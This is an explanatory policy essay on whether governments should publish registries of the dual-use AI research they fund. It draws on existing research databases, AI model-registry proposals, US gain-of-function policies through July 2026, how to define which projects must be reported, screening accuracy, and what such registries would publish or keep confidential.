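# Public registries of funded dual-use research as a tool for AI oversight

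## What a research registry is and how much AI research it would cover

A research registry is a structured, regularly updated record of who funds each research project, how much they pay, who does the work and what it is for. Governments already keep several for the science they fund, mostly so that taxpayers and other researchers can see where the money goes. The proposal would require governments to publish a registry of the artificial intelligence research they fund, so that outsiders can anticipate developments, question the people who chose to fund the work, and notice projects that look dangerous.

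Registries are an ordinary and common tool. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the US Food and Drug Administration, which requires every facility that handles food for American consumers to register its name, address, contact details and the kinds of food it handles. If a batch of lettuce makes people ill, inspectors can use the registry to locate and contact the facilities involved.

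A registry stores what is reported, while a disclosure regime is the set of rules about who must report what, to whom, by when, and with what penalty for failing to. Income tax is the example most people know. Earners and employers report to the tax office by a fixed date and are fined for late or false returns, but almost nobody else sees the returns, so a disclosure regime can work without a public registry. Several of the databases below are public registries with rather weak rules about what goes in them. The EU's chemicals law, REACH, combines strong rules with a registry. Anyone who makes or imports more than a tonne of a substance a year has to register it, with its uses and safety data.

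Dual-use research is research with a legitimate purpose whose results someone could also use to cause serious harm. A study of why a common door lock fails, for example, can help both manufacturers and burglars. An AI example is software that finds security flaws in other software, which helps defenders patch the flaws and attackers exploit them. Without the word "serious", the definition would cover almost all research, since almost any knowledge can be misused.

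### Projects, models and government systems

People who call for an "AI registry" can mean different things. A registry of funded projects has one entry per award (a grant, contract or other agreement by which a public body pays for research), added when the funder commits the money. A registry of AI models has one entry per trained model, usually added around the time of release. Many governments also keep inventories of the AI systems their own agencies use, such as a tool that sorts benefit claims. The same line of work could appear in all three, for example as an award in 2025, a model in 2028 and an agency's software in 2029.

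In September 2024, McKernon and colleagues proposed the most detailed plan for a model registry. Each national government would keep a central database of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Developers would register a model before deploying it and confirm or correct the entry twice a year. An entry would give the model's size, the computing power used to train it, the amount, type and origin of the training data, an outline of its architecture, the hardware, the security around it, and the results of the developer's own tests. Registration would not be a license and would carry no safety standards. Developers who failed to register would face fines set as a percentage of annual turnover, and businesses that build on a frontier model would have to check that it was registered. The registry would be "pragmatically confidential and secure", so the plan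 was mainly meant to inform governments, with informing the public a secondary aim at best.

The US federal government has not taken up the plan. The closest rule in force is in the EU's AI Act, which requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks once a general-purpose model's training passes 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission must publish a list of these models. Since January 2026, California has also required large developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model.

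The United States briefly had its own reporting duty. In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era industrial law, to require reports on large training runs. The duty applied to companies training models with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences, and to owners of very large computing clusters. Companies had to tell the government, but not the public, about training under way or planned, how they protected the model from theft, and the results of their safety tests. The Commerce Department proposed a rule in September 2024 to make the reports quarterly, but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

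The revocation matters for a project registry because the order used to cover some private research still in progress. A registry of publicly funded projects would not cover that research because it leaves out all private work. A model registry of the kind McKernon and colleagues propose would not cover it either, because it includes private work only when it is ready for deployment.

### What anyone can already look up

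Public records of civilian research are fairly detailed. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, runs a search tool called RePORTER. According to NIH's description of the data, each entry has a title, abstract, lead investigator, organization, total cost and keywords, along with any papers and patents that cite the project's support. NIH's *Check Out These Public Federal Funding Databases* (2025) says the tool also covers projects from sister agencies such as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

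The National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of the basic computer science in American universities, lists its awards since 1989 in a database called Award Search. Readers can search it by investigator, institution, program, date, keyword or the program officer who handled the award. Only the abstract of each award is public, and NSF's *Award Search Overview* describes the proposals as the confidential intellectual property of the organizations that submitted them.

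USAspending.gov has the widest coverage and the least detail. Congress called for it in 2006 and strengthened the reporting rules in 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tracking Federal Awards* (2026). The site covers contracts, grants, loans and other assistance from across the government. Agencies must report transactions of $25,000 or more, and recipients must report any subaward they make of $30,000 or more. Defense contracts appear 90 days late. The award description is the most important field for research, but it is one of the weakest. Some descriptions consist of administrative codes and some contain no meaningful information, according to the site's guide, *About the Data* (2025). That is presumably one reason why research agencies still run their own databases.

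Europe has close equivalents. CORDIS, the European Commission's database of projects under the EU research programs, gives each project's objective, dates and total cost, and breaks down the EU's contribution by participant, which US databases do poorly. The UK's Gateway to Research covers awards from the national research councils and the innovation agency, and includes the outputs researchers later report. None of these databases, American or European, has a field for whether a project's results could be misused. They also have no field for computing power, the measure governments have relied on most to identify powerful AI models.

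### One AI award, field by field

In August 2025 NSF announced $75 million for Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science (OMAI), a project to build a family of fully open language models for scientists. The chipmaker Nvidia added $77 million, and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, leads the work. The project is probably about as close as US civilian science funding comes to paying for a large language model outright, so it is a good test of the public record.

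NSF's award record, *Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science*, gives all the basic details, including the award number (2413244), the recipient, the lead researcher (Noah A. Smith), the type of agreement, and the award period, August 15, 2025 to July 31, 2030. It lists an estimated total of $75,000,000, of which NSF had so far legally committed, or obligated, $18,113,644. Ranking projects by obligated money would therefore count this one at about a quarter of its estimated total. The abstract explains in plain language what the models are for and why academics need them. In the autumn of 2025, a reader could learn from the record that a publicly funded group would be training large multimodal models for the next five years, well before most of those models existed.

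HigherGov, a commercial site that republishes federal award data, lists the non-federal funding for this award as zero. Nvidia's $77 million, just over half of the project, appears in NSF's press release but not in the entry. As of November 2025, the entry didn't name the project's partners either, and its only sentence about them was that subawards were planned. The press release lists research teams at four universities (Washington, Hawaii at Hilo, New Hampshire and New Mexico). The University of New Hampshire has reported that its share is more than $500,000, far above the $30,000 threshold, so the subaward should eventually appear on USAspending if Ai2 files the report.

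The entry also leaves out what a person worried about misuse would want to know, including how large the models will be, how much computing power they will use, and what tests they will undergo before release. The abstract mentions protein function prediction in passing, as one of several scientific uses. A biosecurity reviewer might want to ask about that, but could not tell from the record whether anybody already had. Finding the entry at all depends partly on guessing the right search terms, because NSF's program codes file it under research equipment.

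These omissions do little harm for OMAI because Ai2 intends to publish the models and their documentation, which will reveal most of the missing facts. But a project with no plans to publish would have the same sort of entry, and outsiders would have little other information about it.

### How public money reaches AI research

OMAI is a cooperative agreement, which is a grant with closer involvement by the agency. Grants and cooperative agreements have the most detailed public records, because agencies such as NSF and NIH publish an abstract for each. Contract records are less detailed, giving the amount, the supplier, a product code and a line or two of description. The Defense Department also makes heavy use of other transaction agreements (OTAs), which are outside the standard procurement rules.

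Some public research money is not distributed through research awards. The Energy Department owns seventeen national laboratories, and contractors run sixteen of them. A spending database shows a single large management contract for each of those sixteen, with no separate entry for any AI project it covers. GovExec (2026) reports that the administration's latest budget request includes $1.2 billion for AI across the department, part of it for seven AI supercomputers.

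Computing time is even harder to track. The National AI Research Resource pilot, which NSF launched in January 2024, lets academics apply for time on government machines and on machines that companies provide for free. For a group that wants to train a model, this can be more useful than a cash grant. But the researcher receives no money, so USAspending has no payment to record, and a reader has to know to look for the pilot's own list of projects.

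A registry that covered only research awards would also miss hardware purchases. The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal year 2027 includes a new $4.2 billion procurement line called Sovereign Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure, according to Defence Blog, a military news site. Hardware on that scale could determine what military researchers are able to train.

### How public spending compares with private spending

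A White House body adds up federal spending on AI research every year. The latest count is in the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), published in May. It has one column for programs that are mainly about AI and a separate table for the AI-related parts of other programs, such as data management and robotics. Adding the two gives these totals, in millions of dollars:

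| Agency | Fiscal 2025, estimated | Fiscal 2026, requested |
|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health | 1,264.9 | 748.2 |
| National Science Foundation | 890.1 | 516.7 |
| Defense Department, including DARPA | 854.5 | 636.1 |
| Energy Department, including nuclear security | 645.7 | 530.9 |
| All other agencies | 536.1 | 390.9 |
| Total | 4,191.3 | 2,822.8 |

The official figure for 2026 is just over $2.8 billion, but this is a request. The council notes that actual spending in high-priority areas tends to exceed what administrations request, so the $4.2 billion estimate for 2025 is probably the better guide to a normal year. Both figures are incomplete. The National Security Agency and IARPA, the intelligence community's research agency, are listed as participants in the program, but IARPA has no line in the budget tables and the NSA does not appear in the notes on the defense total.

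More of this money goes to medicine than to anything else. NIH has the largest share, and over three quarters of its 2025 figure comes from programs that are not mainly about AI, especially those managing large medical datasets. A registry built on this spending would contain many entries on reading scans and sorting patient records, and relatively few on making general-purpose models more capable.

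Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, totals the capital spending that five companies expect for 2026: $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft, up to $145 billion at Meta and up to $88 billion at SpaceX, which now includes the AI developer xAI. Together they expect to spend as much as $828 billion, which equals NSF's whole $75 million for OMAI about every 48 minutes. The total is roughly 200 times the federal estimate for 2025 and nearly 300 times the request for 2026.

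The comparison is unfair because capital spending pays for data centers and chips, many of which will serve customers and never train an experimental model, while the federal figure is for research. But if only one dollar in twenty supported research, that would still be about $41 billion, ten times the federal total, not counting researchers' salaries. NSF acknowledged this gap when it announced the OMAI award. It cited the cost of powerful models, which now exceeds what university laboratories and federally funded researchers can afford, as a reason for the project.

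A registry limited to publicly funded research would therefore cover almost none of the work that produces the most capable models. The research it did cover would not be representative of that work either, because the council says federal AI research "intentionally complements industry investments", meaning that agencies try to fund what companies neglect.

A registry of publicly funded research would cover a small share of AI research by spending, but a much larger share of the projects that a government ought to answer for. Companies have little commercial reason to study some of the things that governments want for military or intelligence purposes, and much of the most worrying dual-use work could be in that category. Spending is also a poor measure of danger, since a clever method can come out of a small grant. And AI may take up a growing part of a shrinking public science budget.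 Scientific American reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House committee to expect lower overall research funding in 2027 alongside a $5 billion commitment to AI in science.

### What such a registry would be for

Supporters of registries have three uses in mind, and narrow coverage does not damage them equally.

The registry's limits hurt forecasting most. To succeed here, the registry would have to help people predict AI capabilities and their timing better than they could without it. McKernon and colleagues expect a model registry to do this, partly by supporting the use of scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computing power and data used to train it. Award records contain neither quantity, but they are available early, as the OMAI entry was. It is not known whether an early look at a small and unrepresentative part of the field improves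 predictions, but researchers could test this on old awards.

Gaps in coverage matter least for holding funders to account, because the public has the strongest claim to an explanation for research it pays for. Registration has long served this purpose. A company that registers, for example, has to name an agent who can accept legal papers on its behalf, so that anyone with a grievance knows where to send them. A research registry would succeed at this if a legislator or reporter could use it to trace a project to the office that approved it, ask why, and at least occasionally get a decision changed. Website visits would not be evidence of success.

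Detection is the most demanding use of a registry. A risky capability program is a funded effort that aims to build, or is likely to produce, AI abilities that could cause large-scale harm. Reviewers would have to identify such a program from its entry while there was still time to change or stop it, and without so many false alarms that they gave up looking. Forecasters can still see a trend when a few entries are missing, but reviewers need the entry for the one dangerous project, which its funder has the most reason to keep vague. A registry could include every civilian grant in the table above and still miss a program that a national laboratory ran on its general budget.

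## Defining which research must be reported

A government that wants researchers to report risky projects has to tell them which projects count. The United States has tried to do this for the life sciences in six documents since 2012. These documents are useful to anyone designing an AI registry, because most of their problems have little to do with biology.

### Fifteen agents and seven effects

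The first policy appeared in March 2012, during a dispute over two experiments that had altered a deadly bird flu virus so that it could pass between mammals. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012) required agencies to review projects that met two conditions. A project had to involve one of 15 named agents and toxins, such as Ebola virus, the anthrax bacterium or botulinum toxin. It also had to produce, aim to produce, or be "reasonably anticipated" to produce one of seven effects, such as making an agent more transmissible or resistant to treatment. Reviewers then decided whether the project was "dual use research of concern", meaning that someone could directly misapply the results to cause a significant threat with broad consequences.

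A second policy, in September 2014, made universities and other funded institutions responsible for applying the same test. The White House science office (OSTP) summarized the public comments in its *Notice Response to Comments and Notice of Final Action* (2014). Of 18 comments on scope, eleven supported the proposed scope or a narrower one, and seven called for a wider one. One commenter proposed dropping the list of agents and reviewing any research that could produce one of the seven effects. OSTP kept the list because this kind of review would be new to many institutions. A few commenters doubted that institutions had the expertise to recognize dangerous work and expected their judgments to vary considerably.

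A gap in the list became apparent in less than a month. On October 17, 2014, the government paused funding for some experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses, but neither SARS nor MERS was among the 15 agents. An experiment that made a coronavirus more transmissible would have fallen outside the rule that institutions were preparing to apply.

### Judging what an experiment might produce

To end the pause, agencies had to adopt a review along the lines of the U.S. Government's *Recommended Policy Guidance for Departmental Development of Review Mechanisms* (2017). The guidance defined a potential pandemic pathogen as one that is likely to be highly virulent, highly transmissible and capable of uncontrollable spread among people, and did not list specific agents. The review covered projects that would create, transfer or use an enhanced version, meaning one made more transmissible or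 more virulent. Naturally occurring viruses were exempt, however dangerous, as were enhancements that resulted from surveillance or vaccine production.

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the parent of NIH, adopted its own version in 2017. NIH and other funders in the department had to refer research "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use such a pathogen. *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, found that the department had no standard for what the phrase meant. One expert told the auditors it could mean "more likely than not" to some readers and "certain" to others. HHS officials agreed that the wording was subjective. NIH officials thought it was clear enough, although the NIH institute that does most of this work had written its own guidance on applying it, advising staff to include doubtful cases.

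Only four projects went through the review during the life of the framework, according to ASPR's *Research Reviews*, a page run by the department's preparedness agency. Over roughly the same years, NIH supported about 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year that involved the 15 agents, according to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026). Most of those presumably didn't enhance an agent, so the difference doesn't prove that NIH missed cases. But without a standard for referral, outsiders can't tell whether four was about right. As of December 2025, the department had not carried out the auditors' recommendation to write one.

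A May 2024 policy combined the two approaches. Category 1 kept the old structure but had a longer list. It covered a project that used a listed agent and was reasonably anticipated to have a listed outcome, according to Virginia Tech's *Research Categories applicable to the U.S. Government Policy*. Category 2 covered pandemic risk and depended on the expected result. Texas Tech University says it could apply even when the starting agent had no pandemic potential, if the researchers could reasonably anticipate ending up with one that did. The policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025, but President Trump signed an order on May 5 to revise or replace it.

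### One definition, two lists of projects

That order, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (Executive Order 14292), accused the Biden administration of allowing dangerous research with too little oversight. It instructed OSTP to "clearly define the scope of covered research" and to arrange a public source of information about it. In the meantime, it defined dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research as work on a disease-causing agent or toxin, if the work could have significant consequences for society and sought or achieved one of seven outcomes.

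The outcomes match the seven effects of 2012 almost word for word. The list of agents is gone, as the only commenter had suggested twelve years earlier. The 2012 text's exception for immunity research with a clinical or agricultural justification is also gone.

NIH then had to work out which of its projects met the definition. According to the agency's account, reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIH leaders asked the infectious disease institute for projects that could potentially fall under the definition. The staff submitted a shorter list of only those they judged to be DGOF research. The agency's principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, called for the full list and paused everything on it. Both lists used the same definition, but the full list also included projects that only might meet it.

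The longer list included a lot of tuberculosis research. Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, counted at least 22 suspended tuberculosis awards, twelve of them flagged under the outcome about resistance to treatment. Bacteriologists often select resistant strains to learn how a drug works, so an outcome written with weapons in mind can describe an ordinary laboratory method. In a letter to the White House, Memoli flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension. ASM (2025), the microbiologists' society, protested to NIH on behalf of 40 organizations that the suspensions included work long recognized as essential to public health. These critics have an interest in the funding, and a drug-resistant strain can be dangerous. Still, it is hard to believe that a more careful reading would have put tuberculosis at the top of the list.

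### The policy of July 2026

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated July 20, replaced all the earlier policies. It applies to research with a biological agent that could have "significant negative societal consequences" and could lead to one of these outcomes:

1. making the agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules
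2. disrupting a helpful immune response or the effect of a vaccine
3. making the agent resistant to useful drugs or preventive treatments, or harder to detect
4. making the agent more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
5. changing which hosts or tissues the agent infects
6. making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible
7. creating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

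The policy turns the two lists of 2025 into two categories. The government will not fund DGOF research, which is research that seeks or achieves one of the outcomes or has a "substantial risk" of achieving one. Research is "potential DGOF" if it "could potentially" have one of the outcomes. The government may fund this research only after reviewers confirm that it will not become DGOF.

Before applying for money, the lead researcher decides whether the project falls into either category and signs a written attestation of the answer. If the answer is "possibly", the researcher and an institutional review entity write a first analysis of risks and benefits. The entity is a panel of at least five people with relevant expertise and no stake in the project. A designated contact at the institution certifies the application.

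The funding agency checks the attestations on proposals it is considering and looks for cases that researchers missed. If it wants to fund a potential DGOF project, the researcher and the institutional panel write a full assessment and a plan to change the experiments so that no DGOF research takes place. Both go to a single independent review body for the whole government, which should recommend a decision within 90 days where practicable. The agency makes the final decision. Once work begins, the panel reviews it at least yearly. A researcher who finds that the work may have become DGOF research must stop at once and notify the agency within 24 hours.

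In 2014 OSTP dropped the idea of reviewing proposals before submission, after eight commenters pointed out that most proposals never get funded and the effort would be wasted. The new policy brings back early review but requires only a short analysis at first, with a full one if the agency is interested. An AI registry could follow the same sequence, which would limit the heavier paperwork to a few dozen projects instead of thousands.

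The policy gave agencies 90 days to set up the independent body. In early December 2026, ASPR had posted no reviews under the new policy and said it would provide further details about the body later.

### Why scientists find the wording vague

Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls on this research, thinks the policy could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). In the same report, Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, sees it as an attempt to discourage infectious disease research in general. The microbiology society complained that the policy "broadly defines several categories of research" whose loss would weaken the response to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function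 research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

The text supports much of this. It defines "has the potential" to mean that relevant experts would expect the outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood", even if they were far from sure of it, which is a real improvement on 2017. But neither category's definition uses that phrase. One depends on a "substantial risk" and the other on what "could potentially" happen, and the U.S. Government defines neither expression. If experts put the chance of a more transmissible virus at 10%, one careful reviewer could call the experiment DGOF, which would ban it, while another could call it potential DGOF and might approve it.

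The seven outcomes don't narrow the scope much either. The definition of a biological agent includes any microorganism that can harm a living thing, or spoil food, water or equipment. A virus that infects only bacteria would qualify, and changing its host range is the fifth outcome. Only the judgment that such a project could not have significant negative consequences for society keeps it out. Those consequences can include harm to the economy, agriculture or the environment, and even an information hazard, which is a risk from spreading true information.

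### Lists or judgment

The officials who wrote the 2026 policy call their approach "risk-based", in contrast to the earlier lists, and there is a good case for the change. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, a 2025 proposal by Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues in *PLOS Computational Biology*, sets out the arguments. Biotechnologists now combine parts of different organisms, so it is increasingly hard to predict the result from the name of the starting organism. Lists also lag behind new technology, and they can lead people to assume that anything unlisted is safe. Pannu and colleagues would still use lists to control access to whole organisms, where a clear boundary is useful.

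A list can also become hard to update when other rules depend on it. Officials told GAO that SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, was not on the government's list of controlled agents because listing it would have burdened clinics and testing laboratories with inspections and reports during the pandemic. An AI list would have the same problem if listing a technique triggered export controls or security rules as well as the duty to report.

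Experience with the phrase "reasonably anticipated", however, favors using a list. A researcher can quickly check whether a project is on a list, and an auditor can verify the answer. Honest people can disagree about a risk judgment, and a dishonest researcher can use that disagreement as an excuse for not reporting. For a reporting rule, the 2024 hybrid was probably the best of the six designs, because a list guarantees a minimum set of entries and a judgment about outcomes adds cases that nobody foresaw when the list was written.

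A vague definition matters more when reporting has serious consequences. If a report only adds an entry to a registry, a researcher who is unsure can spend an afternoon filing one. In 2025, however, people lost their funding because their research was on the list of possible cases. Researchers who remember that will read any later definition as narrowly as they can, including one written for AI.

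### Research done only on computers

The 2026 policy distinguishes between designing an agent and making it. The ordinary tests apply to any proposal that includes plans to create or modify an agent designed computationally. Purely computational research is not prohibited, even if it designs new forms of biological agents, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on the government's list of concern. Both risk categories refer to research "with a biological agent", so a project that only trains a model probably needs no review. The policy leaves the subject to a group that OSTP will convene to monitor developments where biology and AI meet.

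Officials have long put off deciding whether to cover computational research. In 2013, two commenters asked for computer experiments to be included. Pannu and colleagues note that in 2024 OSTP recommended, but did not require, oversight of models that could help design dangerous agents. Leaving out computational work made sense when a design was of little use without years of laboratory work by the same group. It makes less sense if one group can spend three years training a design model with public money and then release it, leaving others to make what it designs. An AI registry would have to cover the design stage, which the biology rules leave out.

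### Four ways to define reportable AI research

**Subject keywords.** The simplest rule would require a report on any award whose description contains certain terms, such as "autonomous agent", "vulnerability discovery" or "protein design". Software can apply this rule to old awards with almost no effort. Biology could use the names of biological agents, which are specific and hard to avoid in an honest description, but AI has no equivalent. Its general terms appear in thousands of harmless awards, so false alarms would be common. A project to automate hacking could also escape reporting by being described as "software assurance". Keywords also miss projects with thin descriptions, including many contracts and most work inside the national laboratories.

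A threshold for computing used, measured in arithmetic operations, is objective, and researchers have to estimate their computing needs for the budget anyway. Choosing a number that suits public research is harder. As a rough guide, if a rented chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, 10²³ operations cost about $140,000, 10²⁵ cost about $14 million, and 10²⁶ cost about $140 million. President Biden's 2023 order set its general threshold at 10²⁶, which would cost nearly as much as the entire $152 million budget of OMAI, public and private money together. A registry of public awards with that threshold would be almost empty. The order's threshold for models trained on biological sequences was 10²³. An ordinary grant could reach that level, and developers have since built genomic models above it.

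A low computing threshold would cover weather models and other large but harmless projects. It would still miss a group that downloads a powerful open model and adapts it to a dangerous task, because adapting a model takes a tiny fraction of the computing used to train it. Also counting the original training would catch this group, but then every student who adapted the same model would have to report.

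Under an **intended capability** test, the researcher reports what the project is supposed to make possible, as in the part of the DGOF definition about research that "seeks" an outcome. The test can be applied on the day of the award, and the funder already knows most of the answer because it chose the project for its aims. It would catch the software-assurance project if the researcher is honest. False alarms would come mainly from defensive work. A tool that finds security flaws to patch them has the same intended ability as one that finds them for an attack, so both would need an entry. The test would probably miss abilities that nobody planned. For example, a general-purpose model may turn out to be good at chemistry or hacking although its award mentions neither.

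**Measured capability.** A rule could instead depend on how the finished model performs in tests. This would catch unplanned abilities and wouldn't depend on how anyone described the project. But there is nothing to test when the funder signs the award. OMAI's award runs for five years, and a reviewer who waited for test results would lose the early warning that makes an award registry useful. Weak tests would also miss abilities that a skilled user could draw out of the model. The rule would falsely flag models that score well on a benchmark but are of little help in a real laboratory.

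### A worked definition for biological models

Pannu and colleagues want evaluators to judge biological AI models by capability, without reference to particular pathogens. They match each category of dangerous research in the 2024 policy with a model ability. Their highest priority is any ability that could enable, accelerate or simplify the creation of transmissible agents capable of causing a pandemic in people, or a similar event in animals, plants or the environment. They wrote these criteria for testing models before release, but the criteria are easy to adapt to research awards. The adapted rule might add the 2026 policy's likelihood standard and require a report on any award for a model that is meant to have such an ability, or that relevant experts would expect to have it with non-trivial likelihood.

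Consider how three awards would fare:

- A model that predicts which mutations help a virus escape immunity would be reportable, even if its purpose is to design better vaccines. In 2025 this was the only ability among the examples given by Pannu and colleagues that researchers had fully achieved and validated.
- A model that designs more potent toxins would not meet the rule, because a toxin does not spread from person to person. Pannu and colleagues do count toxicity among their concerns, but at a lower priority. A government that cared about assassinations as well as pandemics would need a wider rule.
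- OMAI is the hard case, because of the brief mention of protein function in its abstract. In August 2025 most experts would probably have answered no, since the models did not exist and biology was one use among several. They could not have been confident.

Cases like OMAI need a second step, in which the researchers test the model at a fixed point, such as before release, and update the entry if the model crosses a threshold. Pannu and colleagues want thresholds set in advance and linked to specific precautions. They also explain why the tests are hard to build. A question-and-answer exam suits a chatbot but not a model that outputs genetic sequences. The developers of Evo 2, a large genomic model, had to repurpose an existing performance benchmark for their safety evaluation. Confirming whether a dangerous design works would mean making it, which creates the danger the test is meant to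 prevent, so US officials have asked for harmless proxies.

The best rule for AI would therefore probably use several of these definitions at different times. An award would need an entry at the start if the research was intended or reasonably expected to produce any of the listed abilities. A computing threshold would cover big projects whose researchers expected nothing unusual, and entries would be updated later with test results. Other dangers, such as cyberattacks, would need their own lists of abilities. Keywords are too crude to define the duty to report, but they could help find awards that should have been reported and weren't.

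### Screening 52,000 preprints

*The Biosecurity Blind Spot* (Sharma, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tried a similar search on the titles and abstracts of 52,713 papers posted in 2024 and 2025 on bioRxiv, a site where biologists share work before peer review. A word filter looked for names of agents, laboratory techniques and policy terms taken from US rules and an international export control list. It kept 2,361 papers, or 4.5%.

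OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then scored the 1,000 newest of these from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria, such as altered host range, resistance to treatment and details of how to make an agent. It scored each paper three times, with the criteria in a different order each time. Sharma and colleagues flagged the 232 papers that averaged 3 or more on at least one criterion.

The pipeline clearly distinguishes this kind of biology from other work. The filtered papers scored 1.16 on average, against 0.02 for random bioRxiv papers that had not passed the word filter and 0.001 for random papers from a mostly non-biological site. The results are otherwise shaky. A second language model gave the same filtered papers an average of only 0.19, about a sixth of GPT-4.1's score, so the number of flags depends heavily on the choice of model. GPT-4.1's own scores also varied between runs. On a standard measure of agreement, none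 of the 17 criteria reached the level usually required for reliable conclusions, and only eight reached the lower level for exploratory work. Scores were least consistent for routes to synthesizing or acquiring an agent and for details relevant to weapons, the criteria a security reviewer would care about most.

Nobody has checked the flags against expert judgment on a large scale, so 232 is not a count of dangerous papers. Some flags are probably false alarms, judging by a sample answer in the model's instructions. The sample gives a 3 for deliberate enhancement, enough for a flag, to a paper comparing how strains of bird flu from humans, cattle and mountain lions spread among hamsters. The paper's title mentions no enhancement, and the 2017 guidance expressly exempted viruses as found in nature.

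The number of relevant papers the filter missed is even harder to estimate. It discarded 50,352 papers, and only a random sample of 500 was checked. Even if that sample had contained no relevant papers, up to 0.6% of the discarded papers, or about 300, could have been relevant. Sharma and colleagues also point out that the most sensitive details are usually in the methods section, which they did not read. This problem is worse for award records, because the methods section has not yet been written and the full proposal is confidential.

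### What a good screen would find

Suppose a much better tool screens 10,000 AI awards, of which 50 are reportable. If it catches 90% of the reportable awards and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, it will correctly flag 45 awards, miss 5, and wrongly flag about 498. About 8% of its roughly 543 flags will be correct.

The poor result comes from the rarity of reportable awards more than from any fault in the tool. With the same accuracy, the share of correct flags changes enormously with the number of awards that meet the definition:

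| Truly reportable among 10,000 | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.5 | 500 | 1% |
| 50 | 45 | 498 | 8% |
| 500 | 450 | 475 | 49% |

A screening tool therefore looks good under a broad definition and useless under a narrow one, even if it classifies abstracts equally well under both. Any report of the tool's accuracy should also give the number of awards that the definition covers.

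If 8% of flagged awards qualified, that would be quite a good result for a registry office. Staff would read about 12 flagged awards for each one that qualifies, compared with 200 if they read everything. At half an hour each, 543 awards would take one person about seven weeks. A second reader with the same accuracy, whose mistakes were unrelated to the tool's, would reduce the flagged awards to about 65, of which 62% would qualify, but would miss four or five more that should have been caught. In practice the mistakes would overlap, because the reader and the tool would be working from the same vague abstract. Wrong flags do little harm if a flag leads to a phone call to the researcher, but automatic suspension would halt about 498 harmless projects to catch 45.

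## Deciding what is published and what stays confidential

After choosing which projects researchers must report, a government has to decide who may read the reports. It could post everything online, show the entries only to officials, or give different readers different amounts of detail. US agencies already hold records of sensitive pathogen research and sensitive exports. They publish very little of either, partly for good reasons and partly because no one has required them to publish more.

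### The public list that Section 6 called for

Section 6 of the White House order of May 2025 came close to creating a registry. It required OSTP to include in the new pathogen policy a way for federally funded institutions to report dangerous gain-of-function research. The reporting system had to include a public source of information about the relevant programs and awards, covering all future awards under the new policy and, where the law allowed, awards the government had stopped or suspended under the order. Institutions also had to report research that other funders paid for, as far as the law permitted.

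The order set two limits on publication, national security and the institutions' "legitimate intellectual property interests", but defined neither. Like most executive orders, it created no enforceable rights, so a citizen could not sue for the list.

The new policy was due within 120 days, in early September 2025, but OSTP missed the deadline. Bryce Nickels, a Rutgers geneticist who had reviewed drafts as an NIH contractor until August 2025, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay. OSTP approved the policy on July 20, 2026, more than ten months late.

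### What the July 2026 policy publishes instead

The final U.S. Government policy provides for one regular public document, an annual report by the independent review body on the recommendations it has made to funding agencies. The report must leave out anything that might compromise national security, the safety and security of research, confidential business information, sensitive information about identifiable people, or intellectual property. It doesn't have to include the names of projects, institutions or funders, or whether agencies followed the advice. A one-page count of favorable and unfavorable recommendations would probably comply.

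Officials will receive much more information than the public. When funding agencies are considering risky proposals, they must send the researchers' attestations to the review body and the White House budget office. They must also report every year on the reviewed research to the director of OSTP, the national security adviser and the budget director. The policy doesn't provide for any report to Congress.

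Information about privately funded work will reach the same officials. An institution that receives federal life sciences money must tell its main federal funder once a year about any DGOF or potential DGOF research that others pay for. The agencies will include this information in their yearly reports to the White House but treat it as proprietary business information "as appropriate". Section 6 favored disclosing this research unless the law prevented it, whereas the policy favors confidentiality and leaves agencies to decide when that is inappropriate.

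Section 6 called for a list of suspended awards and of all future awards under the policy, but the policy requires neither. Both would have entries, even though the policy's ban on federal funding for DGOF research ought to mean there are no future DGOF awards. Treatment Action Group had counted at least 22 suspended awards in tuberculosis research alone, and the future awards would include potential DGOF research, which agencies may still fund.

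### The missing guidance

The review body could still add a public list when it writes its own charter and procedures, and agencies could add one in their guidance to research institutions. The policy gave agencies until October 18, 2026 to set up the review body and until November 17 to issue the guidance.

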